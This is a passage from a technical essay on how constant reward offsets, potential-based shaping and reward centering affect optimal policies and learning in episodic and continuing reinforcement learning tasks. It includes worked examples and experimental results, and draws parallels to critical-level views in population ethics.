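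Adding k to both rewards makes the safe policy worth 1 + k and the perilous one (2 + k)/3, so the perilous policy is better when k is below −0.5. At k = −0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, the safe policy is worth 0.4, and the perilous one is worth about 0.47. All the rewards are still positive, and the agent would still avoid certain death, but its best policy now takes a one-half chance of dying at every step.

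Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability should count as death. They know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. The probability might be missing because one of the agent's hypotheses has stopped making predictions, in which case the agent doesn't know what comes next. The agent can handle this ignorance by considering all possible continuations and assuming the worst. If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, and the result is the same as under the death interpretation.

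In the perilous example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. This raises the value of the perilous policy from 2/3 to 4/3 and makes it better than the safe policy. An offset would no longer affect the choice, because it would also shift the rewards in the imagined continuation and add the same amount to every policy's worst case. The effect of an offset on these agents therefore depends on the assumption that the rewards stop. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which interpretation is right, and they note that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

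### When the best policy stays the same

Policies of different lengths swap places at some offset, but a particular offset may be too small to change which policy is best. In the pit example, the goal remains the better choice for any step penalty below 1. In the grid world, the same policy is optimal at r = −0.1 and at r = −0.4. More generally, if there are finitely many policies, all with finite expected lengths, and one is strictly best, it remains best for all sufficiently small offsets. This is not guaranteed in an undiscounted task where the agent can go on forever, as the change at zero in the grid world shows.

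Some changes in the offset leave the best policy unchanged, whatever their size. If the policy with the highest return also has the shortest expected length, adding a step penalty can't make another policy better, because every alternative incurs at least as large an expected total penalty. An example is a robot in a maze whose only exit gives a reward of 1, if only time matters and the fastest route is certain to succeed. Similarly, adding a living reward in pole balancing doesn't change the best policy if that policy also keeps the pole up longest. An offset can also change the ranking of worse policies without changing which policy is best.

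All these results concern the best policy under the given rewards, and a training algorithm may not find that policy. In continuing tasks, where an offset doesn't change the best policy, all the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested performed poorly when the rewards shared a large offset. So if a trained agent behaves differently after an offset is added, that doesn't prove the best policy has changed.

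An agent can also misjudge how long its episodes will last. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, grows more confident that its current path is safe the longer it survives, even if the true risk of death never falls. This happens because it only observes histories in which it has survived. An agent that has never stepped off a cliff may still expect to die if it does. With positive rewards, it would avoid the cliff but underestimate the risks it routinely takes.

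## Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Like a constant offset, these rewards can change the best policy. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

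The slides reduce the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. The move into the goal gives 100, every other move gives −1, and rewards are not discounted. Suppose we add 3 to the reward for every other move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so a round trip gains 1. An agent that goes back and forth forever therefore collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

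Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this side effect. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is potential-based shaping. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still gives 2, but a move back now gives −4. A round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

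### The telescoping sum

Consider an episode that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The terms for s₂ cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of length T, the sum is

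γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the terminal state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Shaping then changes the return of every episode from s₀ by the same amount, regardless of the agent's route or the episode's length. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank. A per-step offset, by contrast, changes the relative returns of policies whose expected episode lengths differ.

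The result also holds for episodes that never end, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^T Φ(s_T) then shrinks towards zero. From any state s, even mid-episode, shaping changes the remaining return by −Φ(s) whichever action comes next, so the best action stays the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) note in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the identity holds for each episode separately, so it also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

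The formula needs γ when the agent discounts. Suppose every state before the end has a potential of 10, and the designer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds nothing until the last step, which gets −10. A discounting agent then has a reason to delay the last step, since the penalty counts for less the later it comes.

### Why other added rewards lack this guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. A designer who knows nothing about how actions lead to states, or about the original rewards, can rely only on potential-based shaping and on multiplying all rewards by a positive number, because any other transformation may make a suboptimal policy look best.

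The theorem applies to added rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Klassen states that, without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to be certain to reach an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it gets no more rewards.

Even given the converse, an added reward that isn't potential-based can be harmless in some environments, as the living reward in pole balancing showed. But the designer has to know something about the task to know that the reward is harmless.

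### The potential of the last state

According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), the original proof covered only endless tasks and tasks with a single absorbing state. Many episodic tasks can end in several states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how shaping can go wrong when an agent is one step from two terminal states.

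| Terminal state | Original reward | Potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward with terminal potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The agent's current state has a potential of zero. With shaping, entering the first terminal state gives a reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The first state, which is worthless, therefore looks better whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

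The error comes from the term γ^T Φ(s_T). When an agent leaves a state, it loses the potential it gained on entering, but it never leaves the last state, so it keeps that state's potential. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends.

He had earlier proposed setting the added reward to zero on the final step instead. This doesn't work because the sum then stops one step sooner and equals γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) − Φ(s₀), so the agent can still gain by choosing which state it finishes from.

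Grześ shows that without discounting, terminal states can have any constant potential C, not just zero, if they all share it and the agent is certain to reach one of them, since every episode then gains the same C. With discounting, a shared constant adds γ^T C, which depends on the episode's length T. If C is 10 and γ is 0.9, a one-step episode gains 9 and a three-step episode gains 7.29, so the agent has an extra reason to finish early.

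When training runs have a time limit, someone must decide whether reaching it counts as the end of the episode. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if other runs continue past the same state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the time limit as an interruption and keep the state's usual potential. With their limit of 324 steps and γ at 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4 percent of the largest potential, so the choice hardly matters there, but it could matter a great deal with a limit of 20 steps.

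Some designers keep a non-zero final potential on purpose. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) do so in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* because, when only the goal gives a reward, Grześ's rule gives every failed episode the same return, however far from the goal the agent stopped. They let the final potential bias one learner, which explores. A second learner uses the same experience with the original rewards, so it can still converge to the best policy for the original task.

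### A constant potential

A potential is supposed to indicate which states are promising, so giving every state the same one might seem pointless. With discounting, however, it has an effect. Let every state before the end have the potential c/(1 − γ), and let terminal states have zero. On an ordinary step, the added reward is

γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = −c,

which is the per-step offset for a critical level of c. On the step that ends the episode, the first term is zero and the added reward is −c/(1 − γ).

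With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is 10. An episode of one step consists only of a final step, so its charge is 10. In an episode of three steps, the charges are 1, 1 and 10, and discounting gives

1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10.

The total is the same for every length, as the telescoping sum requires.

| Episode length | Charge from an ordinary offset | Extra charge on the last step | Total |
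|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 7.29 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 3.49 | 10 |
| No end | 10 | None | 10 |

The penalty of 10 on the last step consists of 1 for the step itself and 9 for the steps that would have followed, since 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The agent therefore loses the critical level for every step, whether or not the step happens. Stopping early doesn't reduce the total discounted penalty, so length no longer matters in itself.

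An ordinary offset omits this last charge. It equals the shaping reward from the same constant potential when that potential is not set to zero at the end. The term γ^T c/(1 − γ) then remains uncanceled, and the full sum is −c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), the discounted charge for an ordinary critical level. A step penalty therefore changes the best policy for the same reason that Grześ's two terminal states do. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, identify this omission in earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who analyzed constant reward shifts as a way to influence exploration.

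In the earlier example, episode A has one reward of 5 and episode B has three rewards of 2. At γ = 0.9 with no offset, B has the higher discounted return, 5.42 to 5. An ordinary offset with c = 1 puts A ahead, 4 to 2.71. With the correction, the returns are −5 for A and −4.58 for B, so B leads by 0.42, as it did without an offset.

The earlier formula gives the effective critical level as z − b, where z is the value of the steps after the end and b is the offset. The correction lowers z by as much as b, so the level stays at zero. Given a fixed list of possible people, a population axiology could do the same by also subtracting c for each possible person who never exists. The total subtracted would then be the same for every population, so the critical level would not affect the ranking.

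The constant can also be added to a potential that varies between states. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that adding K to the potential of every non-terminal state subtracts K(1 − γ) from the reward on each ordinary step and K on the terminal step. This lowers the discounted return of every episode that reaches a terminal state by exactly K.

### Why this fails without discounting

When γ is 1, c/(1 − γ) is undefined, and no constant potential can produce a per-step offset. A constant potential Φ adds Φ − Φ = 0 to the reward on each ordinary step and subtracts a single amount at the end of the episode.

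Varying the potential from state to state can't produce a constant per-step penalty if the agent can return to a state. A penalty of c per step would require the potential to fall by c each time the agent moves. After a loop of four steps it would have to be 4c lower, but the agent is back in the state where it started, so the potential is the same as before.

A potential that also depends on time avoids this obstacle. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, and the potential is −ct after t steps and zero once the episode ends. Each step before the last then adds a reward of −c, and the last adds c(T − 1), so the total is zero. Forbes and colleagues derive the same kind of correction differently. They show that any added reward already has the potential-based form on every step but the last, and they subtract the accumulated extra reward at the end, with an adjustment for discounting. The final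 correction depends on how many steps the agent has taken, so it can't be a constant.

### What the correction does to learning

Two reward functions with the same best policy can be very different to learn from, and Wiewiora explains one reason in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that gets the original rewards but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. Adding a constant potential therefore has the same effect as starting with more optimistic or pessimistic estimates.

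Müller and Kudenko show how much the initial Q-values can matter. They trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid and used the best possible potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the shaped reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. Agents whose Q-values started at zero learned quickly, but those starting at 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action before it can tell which is best. If it starts at −1, a bad action that it happens to try early can look better than the untried ones.

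They suggest shifting the potential by a constant to correct such a mismatch. But because of the terminal condition, the shift adds the same large reward or penalty to every step that ends an episode, whether the agent has reached the goal or fallen into a trap. Early in training, before the agent has learned that the totals are equal, this may lead it to seek any ending or avoid all of them.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar observed an effect of this kind. Their agent had to cross a small grid with a strip of lava that ended the episode. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Since terminal states have a potential of zero, stepping into the lava canceled the agent's negative potential and gave it a positive reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward was about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. Shaping changed the return of a fatal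 episode and a successful one by the same amount, yet in the first 500,000 training steps, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23 percent without shaping.

The other potential used the shortest path around obstacles. On the lava task, agents using it learned faster than agents without shaping, with early deaths at 29 percent. But on a task with walls instead of lava and a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 agents with this potential never learned, while all 10 without shaping did. Adding a constant of 1 to the potential turned the small bonus for standing still into a penalty, yet 2 of 10 agents still failed. The per-step part of the shaping reward was therefore not the whole cause of the failures, although ten runs are too few to say whether the shift helped.

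A correction on the last step can work much better if the other rewards average about zero. Forbes and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, with a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions. In one setting, agents with the uncorrected bonus eventually averaged 60.5 steps per episode. When the accumulated bonus was subtracted at the end, agents averaged 635.9 steps, close to the limit of 640, because many positive rewards were followed by one very large penalty. When Forbes and colleagues also subtracted the average bonus from each step, agents averaged 51.8 steps. Subtracting the average bonus is a per-step offset, and the final correction keeps it from changing the best policy.

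### Centering rewards in episodic tasks

De Asis and colleagues apply the constant potential to reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Centering was designed for continuing tasks, where subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. To use it in episodic tasks, they subtract c, the running estimate, from the reward on each step before the last, and c/(1 − γ) from the reward on the last step.

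The simplest test shows why the final reward needs a correction. An agent starts in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid and gets −1 at every step until it reaches the opposite corner. If the estimate settles at −1, centering turns every ordinary reward into 0. Without the correction, the final reward would also be 0, and the agent would have no reason to reach the corner. With the correction and γ at 0.9, the final reward is −1 + 10 = 9. The shortest route takes 18 steps and has a discounted return of about −8.5 before centering and 1.5 after. Corrected centering adds the same 10 to the return of every route, so the shortest remains the best.

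De Asis and colleagues compared Q-learning with and without corrected centering on this grid and on a sparse version, where the agent gets 1 at the end and 0 before that. They counted completed episodes per step and averaged the results over 100 runs. Centering helped significantly with the −1 rewards and made little difference in the sparse version.

They had predicted this pattern because centering reduces how far value estimates have to move from their initial values, which matters more when values differ widely between states. Along the shortest route, the values range from −8.5 to −1 in the first version and from 0.17 to 1 in the second, a spread nine times smaller. Both methods also did worse in the sparse version, so the difficulty of finding the corner may have hidden any benefit. The best setting in the sparse version also updated c at the slowest rate tested, which makes the method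 nearly the same as ordinary Q-learning.

The larger experiments used neural networks and streaming algorithms, which learn from each step as it arrives and don't store past experience. Each result averages 30 runs.

| Tasks | Centering helped | Little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Five MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games | Asterix, Freeway, Seaquest, Space Invaders | Breakout |
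| Five MuJoCo tasks, with simulated moving bodies | Ant, HalfCheetah | Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d |
| Reaching a target with −1 per step | Easy and hard versions | None |

Ant and HalfCheetah had the largest returns of the five MuJoCo tasks, which fits the explanation about distance. The improvement on the reaching task fits it too. De Asis and colleagues built that task to resemble the first grid, and made the hard version by shrinking the target so that episodes would last longer.

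Centering never did worse than the original algorithm in these tests, partly because of tuning. De Asis and colleagues tried six update rates for c in the larger experiments and reported the best. A rate of zero would give the original algorithm, so a sufficiently low rate should do about as well. They acknowledge the extra tuning as a limitation. They also didn't test centering without the correction on the last step, so the experiments don't measure how much the correction contributed.

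The shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential, whereas c changes during training. De Asis and colleagues therefore treat c as an extra parameter of the value estimate, shared by all non-terminal states. They prove that learning converges when the policy is fixed and the estimates are linear in their parameters. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or a policy that improves during learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) says it is unresolved how the speed at which shaping rewards adapt relates to the learner's stability.

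They also give a version for undiscounted episodes, with a constant potential of c instead of c/(1 − γ). At γ = 1, it leaves every ordinary reward unchanged and subtracts c once at the end, so it shifts the value estimates without adding a per-step penalty. If every policy is certain to end, this subtracts c exactly once from each policy's return and the ranking stays the same. An agent that never reached an end would avoid the subtraction, which is why the undiscounted theorem requires every policy to reach one.

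## Using the average reward as the critical level

A designer who adds a step penalty has to choose its size. Reward centering takes its constant from the rewards, which makes sense when episodes repeat. If a new episode starts whenever the last one ends, each step spent on the current episode delays all the later ones, and the agent loses the reward it could otherwise have collected. The task therefore sets the critical level for a step at ρ*, the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy achieves.

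*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes how to set up such a task by replacing the terminal state with a reset state, where the agent's only action returns it to a starting state with a reward of zero. With the usual terminal state, endless steps with zero reward follow every episode, so all policies that finish have a long-run average reward of zero. Returning to a starting state makes the average depend on how the agent behaves in each episode.

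### From an average to a charge per step

Let J be a policy's expected return per episode, and let L be the expected number of steps from the start of one episode to the start of the next, including any reset. Over a large number n of independent episodes, the agent collects about nJ in reward over about nL steps, so its long-run average reward per step is J/L, by the renewal-reward theorem.

J/L generally differs from the mean of the episodes' per-step averages. The earlier policy produces episode A (one reward of 5) or episode B (three rewards of 2) with equal probability. If resets take no time, its expected return of 5.5 and expected length of 2 give 2.75 per step. The mean of the two episodes' averages, 5 and 2, is 3.5, which is too high because it weights them equally even though B has three times as many steps as A. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning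 in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving the same distance first at 20 kilometers per hour and then at 40. The average speed is about 27, not 30, because the slow leg takes twice as long.

Since ρ* is the highest average, every policy satisfies J/L ≤ ρ*. Multiplying by L, which is positive, gives

J − ρ*L ≤ 0,

with equality exactly when J/L = ρ*. The policies that maximize J − ρ*L are therefore the same ones that maximize the average reward, and their value is zero. This is the critical-level formula G − cT in expectation, with c = ρ* and with T counting the reset steps. If every reset takes τ steps, the charge for it is ρ*τ in every episode. Leaving it out raises the best value from zero to ρ*τ but doesn't affect the ranking.

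The earlier formula gives the same answer. It defines the effective critical level as the value of each step after the end minus the offset. When the agent goes on to further episodes, those steps are worth ρ* on average under the best policy, so with no offset the level is ρ*.

Applying the charge requires knowing ρ*, which seems to require knowing the best policy already. But any guess c can be tested. If some policy has a positive value of J − cL, its average is above c, so the guess is too low. If every policy has a negative value, the guess is too high. Dinkelbach's method uses this to find the best ratio:

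1. Start with a guess c that some policy's average reaches, and find the policy with the highest J − cL.
2. Replace c with that policy's average, J/L.
3. Repeat until the highest value is zero.

Suppose a reset takes one step, so that A takes 2 steps in all and B takes 4. At c = 0, B has the higher value, 6 to 5, so c becomes B's average, 1.5. At c = 1.5, A has a value of 2 and B has zero, so c becomes A's average, 2.5. At c = 2.5, A has a value of zero and B has −4, so the search stops with ρ* = 2.5. The value of c rises each round until it reaches ρ*, which takes finitely many rounds if there are finitely many policies.

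Learning algorithms can estimate the level while they improve the policy. Shtossel and colleagues describe R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993 and which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. A later algorithm, SMART, handles actions that take different amounts of time by subtracting the estimated average multiplied by the action's duration. SMART estimates the average by dividing the total reward so far by the total time. Shtossel and colleagues point out that this estimate can be wrong if rewards or durations change over time.

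The equivalence covers only the best policies, and the charge can rank the others differently from their averages. Suppose resets take 12 steps. A then averages 5/13, or about 0.38, and B averages 6/15, or 0.4. Adding a one-step episode with a reward of 13, which averages 1, raises ρ* to 1. At that charge, A is worth 5 − 13 = −8 and B is worth 6 − 15 = −9. B is still better to repeat forever, but A is better to go through once before returning to the new episode, because B delays the return by two more steps. With a fixed critical level, the ranking of A and B wouldn't depend on what else was available.

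### Short and long resets

With a reset of τ steps, repeating A gives an average reward of 5/(1 + τ) per step, and repeating B gives 6/(3 + τ). The last two columns of the table show each episode's return after subtracting ρ* for every step, including the reset steps.

| Reset steps, τ | Average of A | Average of B | Best average, ρ* | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −9 |
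| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

When resets are short, A ranks above B because B's one extra unit of return is less than the agent would earn on average in the two extra steps B takes. B ranks higher when resets are long. When resets take no time, the ranking is the one economists get by copying populations until their sizes match. As resets get longer, ρ* falls towards zero and the ranking approaches that of the total view.

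A and B tie at an average of 0.5, the same critical level at which they tied before. The two must match because when both episodes achieve the best average, using that average as the critical level gives both a value of zero, and A and B are equally good only at a critical level of 0.5. A penalty for resetting leads to the same level. If resets are instant but subtract K from the reward, the averages are 5 − K and (6 − K)/3, which tie at 0.5 when K = 4.5.

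Wan and colleagues found a similar effect with their simulated walking robots. Besides the continuing tasks described earlier, they trained agents on episodic versions, in which rewards stopped counting when the robot fell. A step after a fall was therefore worth nothing in the episodic version and roughly the average reward in the continuing one, so agents lost less reward by falling in the continuing version. They then ran the trained policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. With one algorithm, soft actor-critic, the humanoid robot fell about 164 times after continuing training and received a reward of 8.0 per step. After episodic training, it fell 1.4 times on average and received 6.2 per step.

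Most of the other combinations of robot and algorithm also earned more and fell more often after continuing training. A higher reset cost generally led to fewer falls. For the humanoid with soft actor-critic, raising the cost from 1 to 100 reduced falls from about 215 to 2. The reward per step, excluding the reset cost, stayed at about 7.6, so the humanoid didn't need to fall often to earn that much.

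Dewanto and Gallagher suggest that replacing the terminal state with a reset state leaves the best policy unchanged. Their evidence is that two versions of Q-learning, one maximizing total reward and the other average reward, reached the same performance on a grid task and a taxi task. But A and B are a counterexample, because with a one-step reset, B has the higher return and A has the higher average reward.

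The grid task couldn't have revealed the difference between the two criteria. The agent gets 1 for the move into the goal and −1 for every other move, so an episode of T moves has a return of 2 − T and, counting one reset step, an average reward per step of (2 − T)/(T + 1). Both values fall as T rises, so both criteria favor the fastest route.

The average reward can also fail to reflect a designer's preference for reaching the goal quickly. If every step gives −1 and resets are instant, all policies average −1, however long they take to reach the goal. Adding a single reset step with zero reward gives faster policies a higher average, since an episode of T steps then averages −T/(T + 1).

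Using the average reward as the critical level doesn't always cancel a constant offset. If the designer adds k to every reward, including those during resets, ρ* also rises by k and the ranking stays the same. But suppose resets take 12 steps and the designer subtracts 0.5 only from rewards within episodes. A then averages 4.5/13, or about 0.35, and B averages 4.5/15, or 0.3, so A becomes the better choice, although B was better before. If resets are instant, every step is within an episode, so the offset doesn't change the ranking.

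### Large background populations

Population ethics has a similar result. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if the background population (the people a choice doesn't affect) is large enough, the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare.

Suppose the background contains N people with average welfare c, and the choice adds n people with average welfare w̄. The average for everyone exceeds c by

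(nw̄ + Nc)/(n + N) − c = n(w̄ − c)/(n + N).

The numerator on the right is the critical-level value of the added people. If m other people were added instead, the numerator would be their critical-level value and the denominator would be m + N. If N is much larger than n and m, the two denominators are almost equal, so the addition with the higher critical-level value also gives the higher average.

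How large N must be depends on the comparison. Suppose population A is again one person at welfare 5, population B is three people at welfare 2, and the background average is zero. At a critical level of zero, B is better, 6 to 5. The overall averages are 5/(1 + N) for A and 6/(3 + N) for B, so B has the higher average only if the background has more than nine people. These are the formulas for resets with N in place of τ, because a reset step with zero reward affects the average in the same way as a background person with zero welfare.

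Tarsney and Thomas set the level to the background's average, which is fixed before the choice. With zero-reward resets, this average is always zero, and a level of zero gives the right answer only when resets are long enough. In the example with a four-step reset, it favors B, although A has the higher average. The level ρ* is 1 there and correctly favors A. ρ* gives the right answer for resets of any length because it also includes the rewards within episodes. It therefore depends on what the agent can do, and a better policy raises it.

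Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is very large, since it can include past people, animals and any distant aliens. Its size affects how much weight the average view gives to the number of future people. In one of their examples, ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise everyone to 2 or add n people at 1.5. Without a background, the average view favors raising everyone to 2, however large n is, because adding people at 1.5 always leaves the average below 1.5.

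If there are also ten trillion background people with average welfare zero, and n is 100 billion, raising everyone else to 2 gives an overall average of about 0.002, while adding the new people gives about 0.016. The larger population is now better on the average view, as it is on the total view. Tarsney and Thomas conclude that arguments for preventing human extinction based on the number of future people may succeed even if the value of a population isn't a sum over its members.

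The background's average matters as well as its size. If the average were 2 in this example, the new people at 1.5 would be below the critical level, and adding more of them would make things worse. In the 2022 version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas consider how someone might exploit this. Inhabitants of another galaxy who accept the total view could create many beings with welfare near zero. This would move the critical level closer to zero for people here who accept the average view. The tactic may have little effect in practice, because the average of a large enough existing background would be hard to change.

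### Reward centering in continuing tasks

In continuing tasks with discounting, subtracting the average reward is meant to make a good policy easier to learn. Earlier algorithms for maximizing the average reward already subtracted an estimate of it. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to discounted methods, which prompted its recent use there. Its method subtracts the average reward of the agent's current policy, which may be lower than ρ*.

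A state's value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. If a policy's average reward is r̄, each state's value is r̄/(1 − γ) plus a part that depends on the state. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states, where one move gives a reward of 3 and the other two give nothing, so the average reward is 1.

| Discount factor, γ | Shared term | Values of the three states | Values after centering |
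|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

Only the differences between values matter for choosing actions. At γ = 0.99, these differences are at most about 2, but without centering the agent has to learn a value near 100 for every state. Small percentage errors in these large values can hide the differences. Adding a large constant to every reward makes this problem worse. Centering prevents that by subtracting the constant as part of the estimated average reward.

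Naik and colleagues tested this on a queuing task, where an agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 as servers become free. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards, then removed the constant from the scores for comparison. Standard Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, while Q-learning with centering behaved much the same. In a game of catching falling fruit, standard Q-learning did well with the original rewards even at large discount factors, but its performance varied considerably when the rewards were shifted, and centering again removed this sensitivity.

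The simplest way to estimate the average is to keep a running mean of the observed rewards. This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but gives the wrong average when it follows one policy while learning about another. In one test on a row of seven states, the running mean settled near 0.5, although the policy the agent was learning about had an average of 0.25. Naik and colleagues therefore also developed value-based centering, which adjusts the estimate using the same prediction error that updates the state values. An inaccurate estimate doesn't by itself prevent learning, since ordinary Q-learning is equivalent to using a fixed estimate of zero.

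Wan and colleagues extended the tests to 15 larger tasks with simulated robots. They added 100 to every reward and trained four algorithms on each task. Performance fell in nearly all 60 combinations, and some agents ended up worse than a random policy. Value-based centering removed this harm and also improved performance in many tasks with the original rewards. Soft actor-critic improved by 158 percent on average, but this came mostly from one swimming task. Its average improvement on the other 14 was about 7 percent.

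Naik and colleagues had found that centering prevented performance from declining as γ approached 1, but in these tasks Wan and colleagues still saw declines in many cases, although much smaller than without centering. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also reports declines in some tasks at large discount factors. Wan and colleagues also found that the running mean worked surprisingly well even for algorithms that learn about a different policy from the one they follow, though value-based centering worked better.

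According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026), value-based centering can be unreliable with neural networks. When a learner stores values in a table, each update changes a prediction in exact proportion to the error. In a network, an update for one state also affects others, so the changes are no longer exactly proportional to the errors. Rojas and Lee propose adjusting the average according to how much the predictions actually changed.

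On the Atari game Breakout, the standard adjustment made the estimated average diverge in an undiscounted algorithm, and the new one reduced the instability. On Pong, with discounted Q-learning and value-based centering, the standard adjustment was stable but led to lower scores than the new one. This comparison covers only eight runs on a single game, so it's unclear how widely the improvement applies.

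## What offsets have done to trained agents

Subtracting the average reward can make learning easier in a continuing task, which never ends. In a task where the agent chooses when to finish, the same subtraction can make it finish sooner. Experiments with recommender systems, simulated robots and language models give some idea of how large the effect is.

### A recommender that chooses when to stop

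In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to lead users gradually towards an item that a platform wants to promote. To interest a science-fiction fan in a comedy, for example, it might first recommend films that mix the two genres. The model can recommend up to ten items and can stop earlier. A second model, trained on records of real users' choices, simulates the user and estimates how likely they are to accept each item.

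Hou and colleagues score a path on three measures: the average chance that the user accepts the recommended items, the increase in the log probability of accepting the target, and the number of places the target climbs in the user's predicted ranking. The reward for each step is the change in score from adding an item, so the rewards add up to the score of the whole path. The average step reward was positive on all three measures, so longer paths tended to score higher.

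They trained separate models on each measure, with five runs per setting, using film and book data. Within a few hundred updates, path lengths approached the maximum of ten, and the model recommended nearly the same items to everyone.

A theorem in the paper describes a simplified learner that decides only whether to stop. It stops at each step with the same probability, p. Let μ_t be the expected reward of step t if the path gets that far, and suppose these numbers stay fixed during training. The path reaches step t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1), so the expected return is

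J = μ₁ + μ₂(1 − p) + μ₃(1 − p)² + …,

with one term for each step up to the maximum length. If every μ_t is at least some positive number μ_min, lowering p always raises J. Training by gradient ascent, which changes p in whichever direction raises J, therefore pushes p towards zero. Progress slows as p shrinks, but once p is below one half, 1/p grows by at least μ_min/4 per unit of training time. After a long training time s, p is at most K/s for some constant K. This is a rate of O(1/s), which means that ten times as much training lowers the bound on p by a factor of ten.

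In this simplified model, never stopping is also the best policy, so the learner in the theorem is approaching its optimum. By the same reasoning, if the designer subtracts a constant larger than every μ_t, J rises with p and the learner moves towards stopping immediately. If every μ_t equals the same number m, subtracting exactly m makes J independent of p. Subtracting slightly less than m then leads to the longest possible path, and subtracting slightly more leads to the shortest.

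### Fixed offsets and a measured mean

Hou and colleagues tested fixed offsets on the book data, using only the increase in the target's log probability as the reward. They divided each step's reward by its standard deviation and tried six offsets from 0 to −1.0, at intervals of 0.2. Their formula subtracts the offset, but the results make sense only if negative values penalize each step, so an offset of −0.8 is a critical level of 0.8 standard deviations. They tracked path lengths over the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data.

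| Offset, in standard deviations | Path length |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | About 10 |
| −0.6 | Unstable from epoch to epoch |
| −0.8 | About 1 |
| −1.0 | Almost 0 |
| Minus the measured mean | 3 to 4 |

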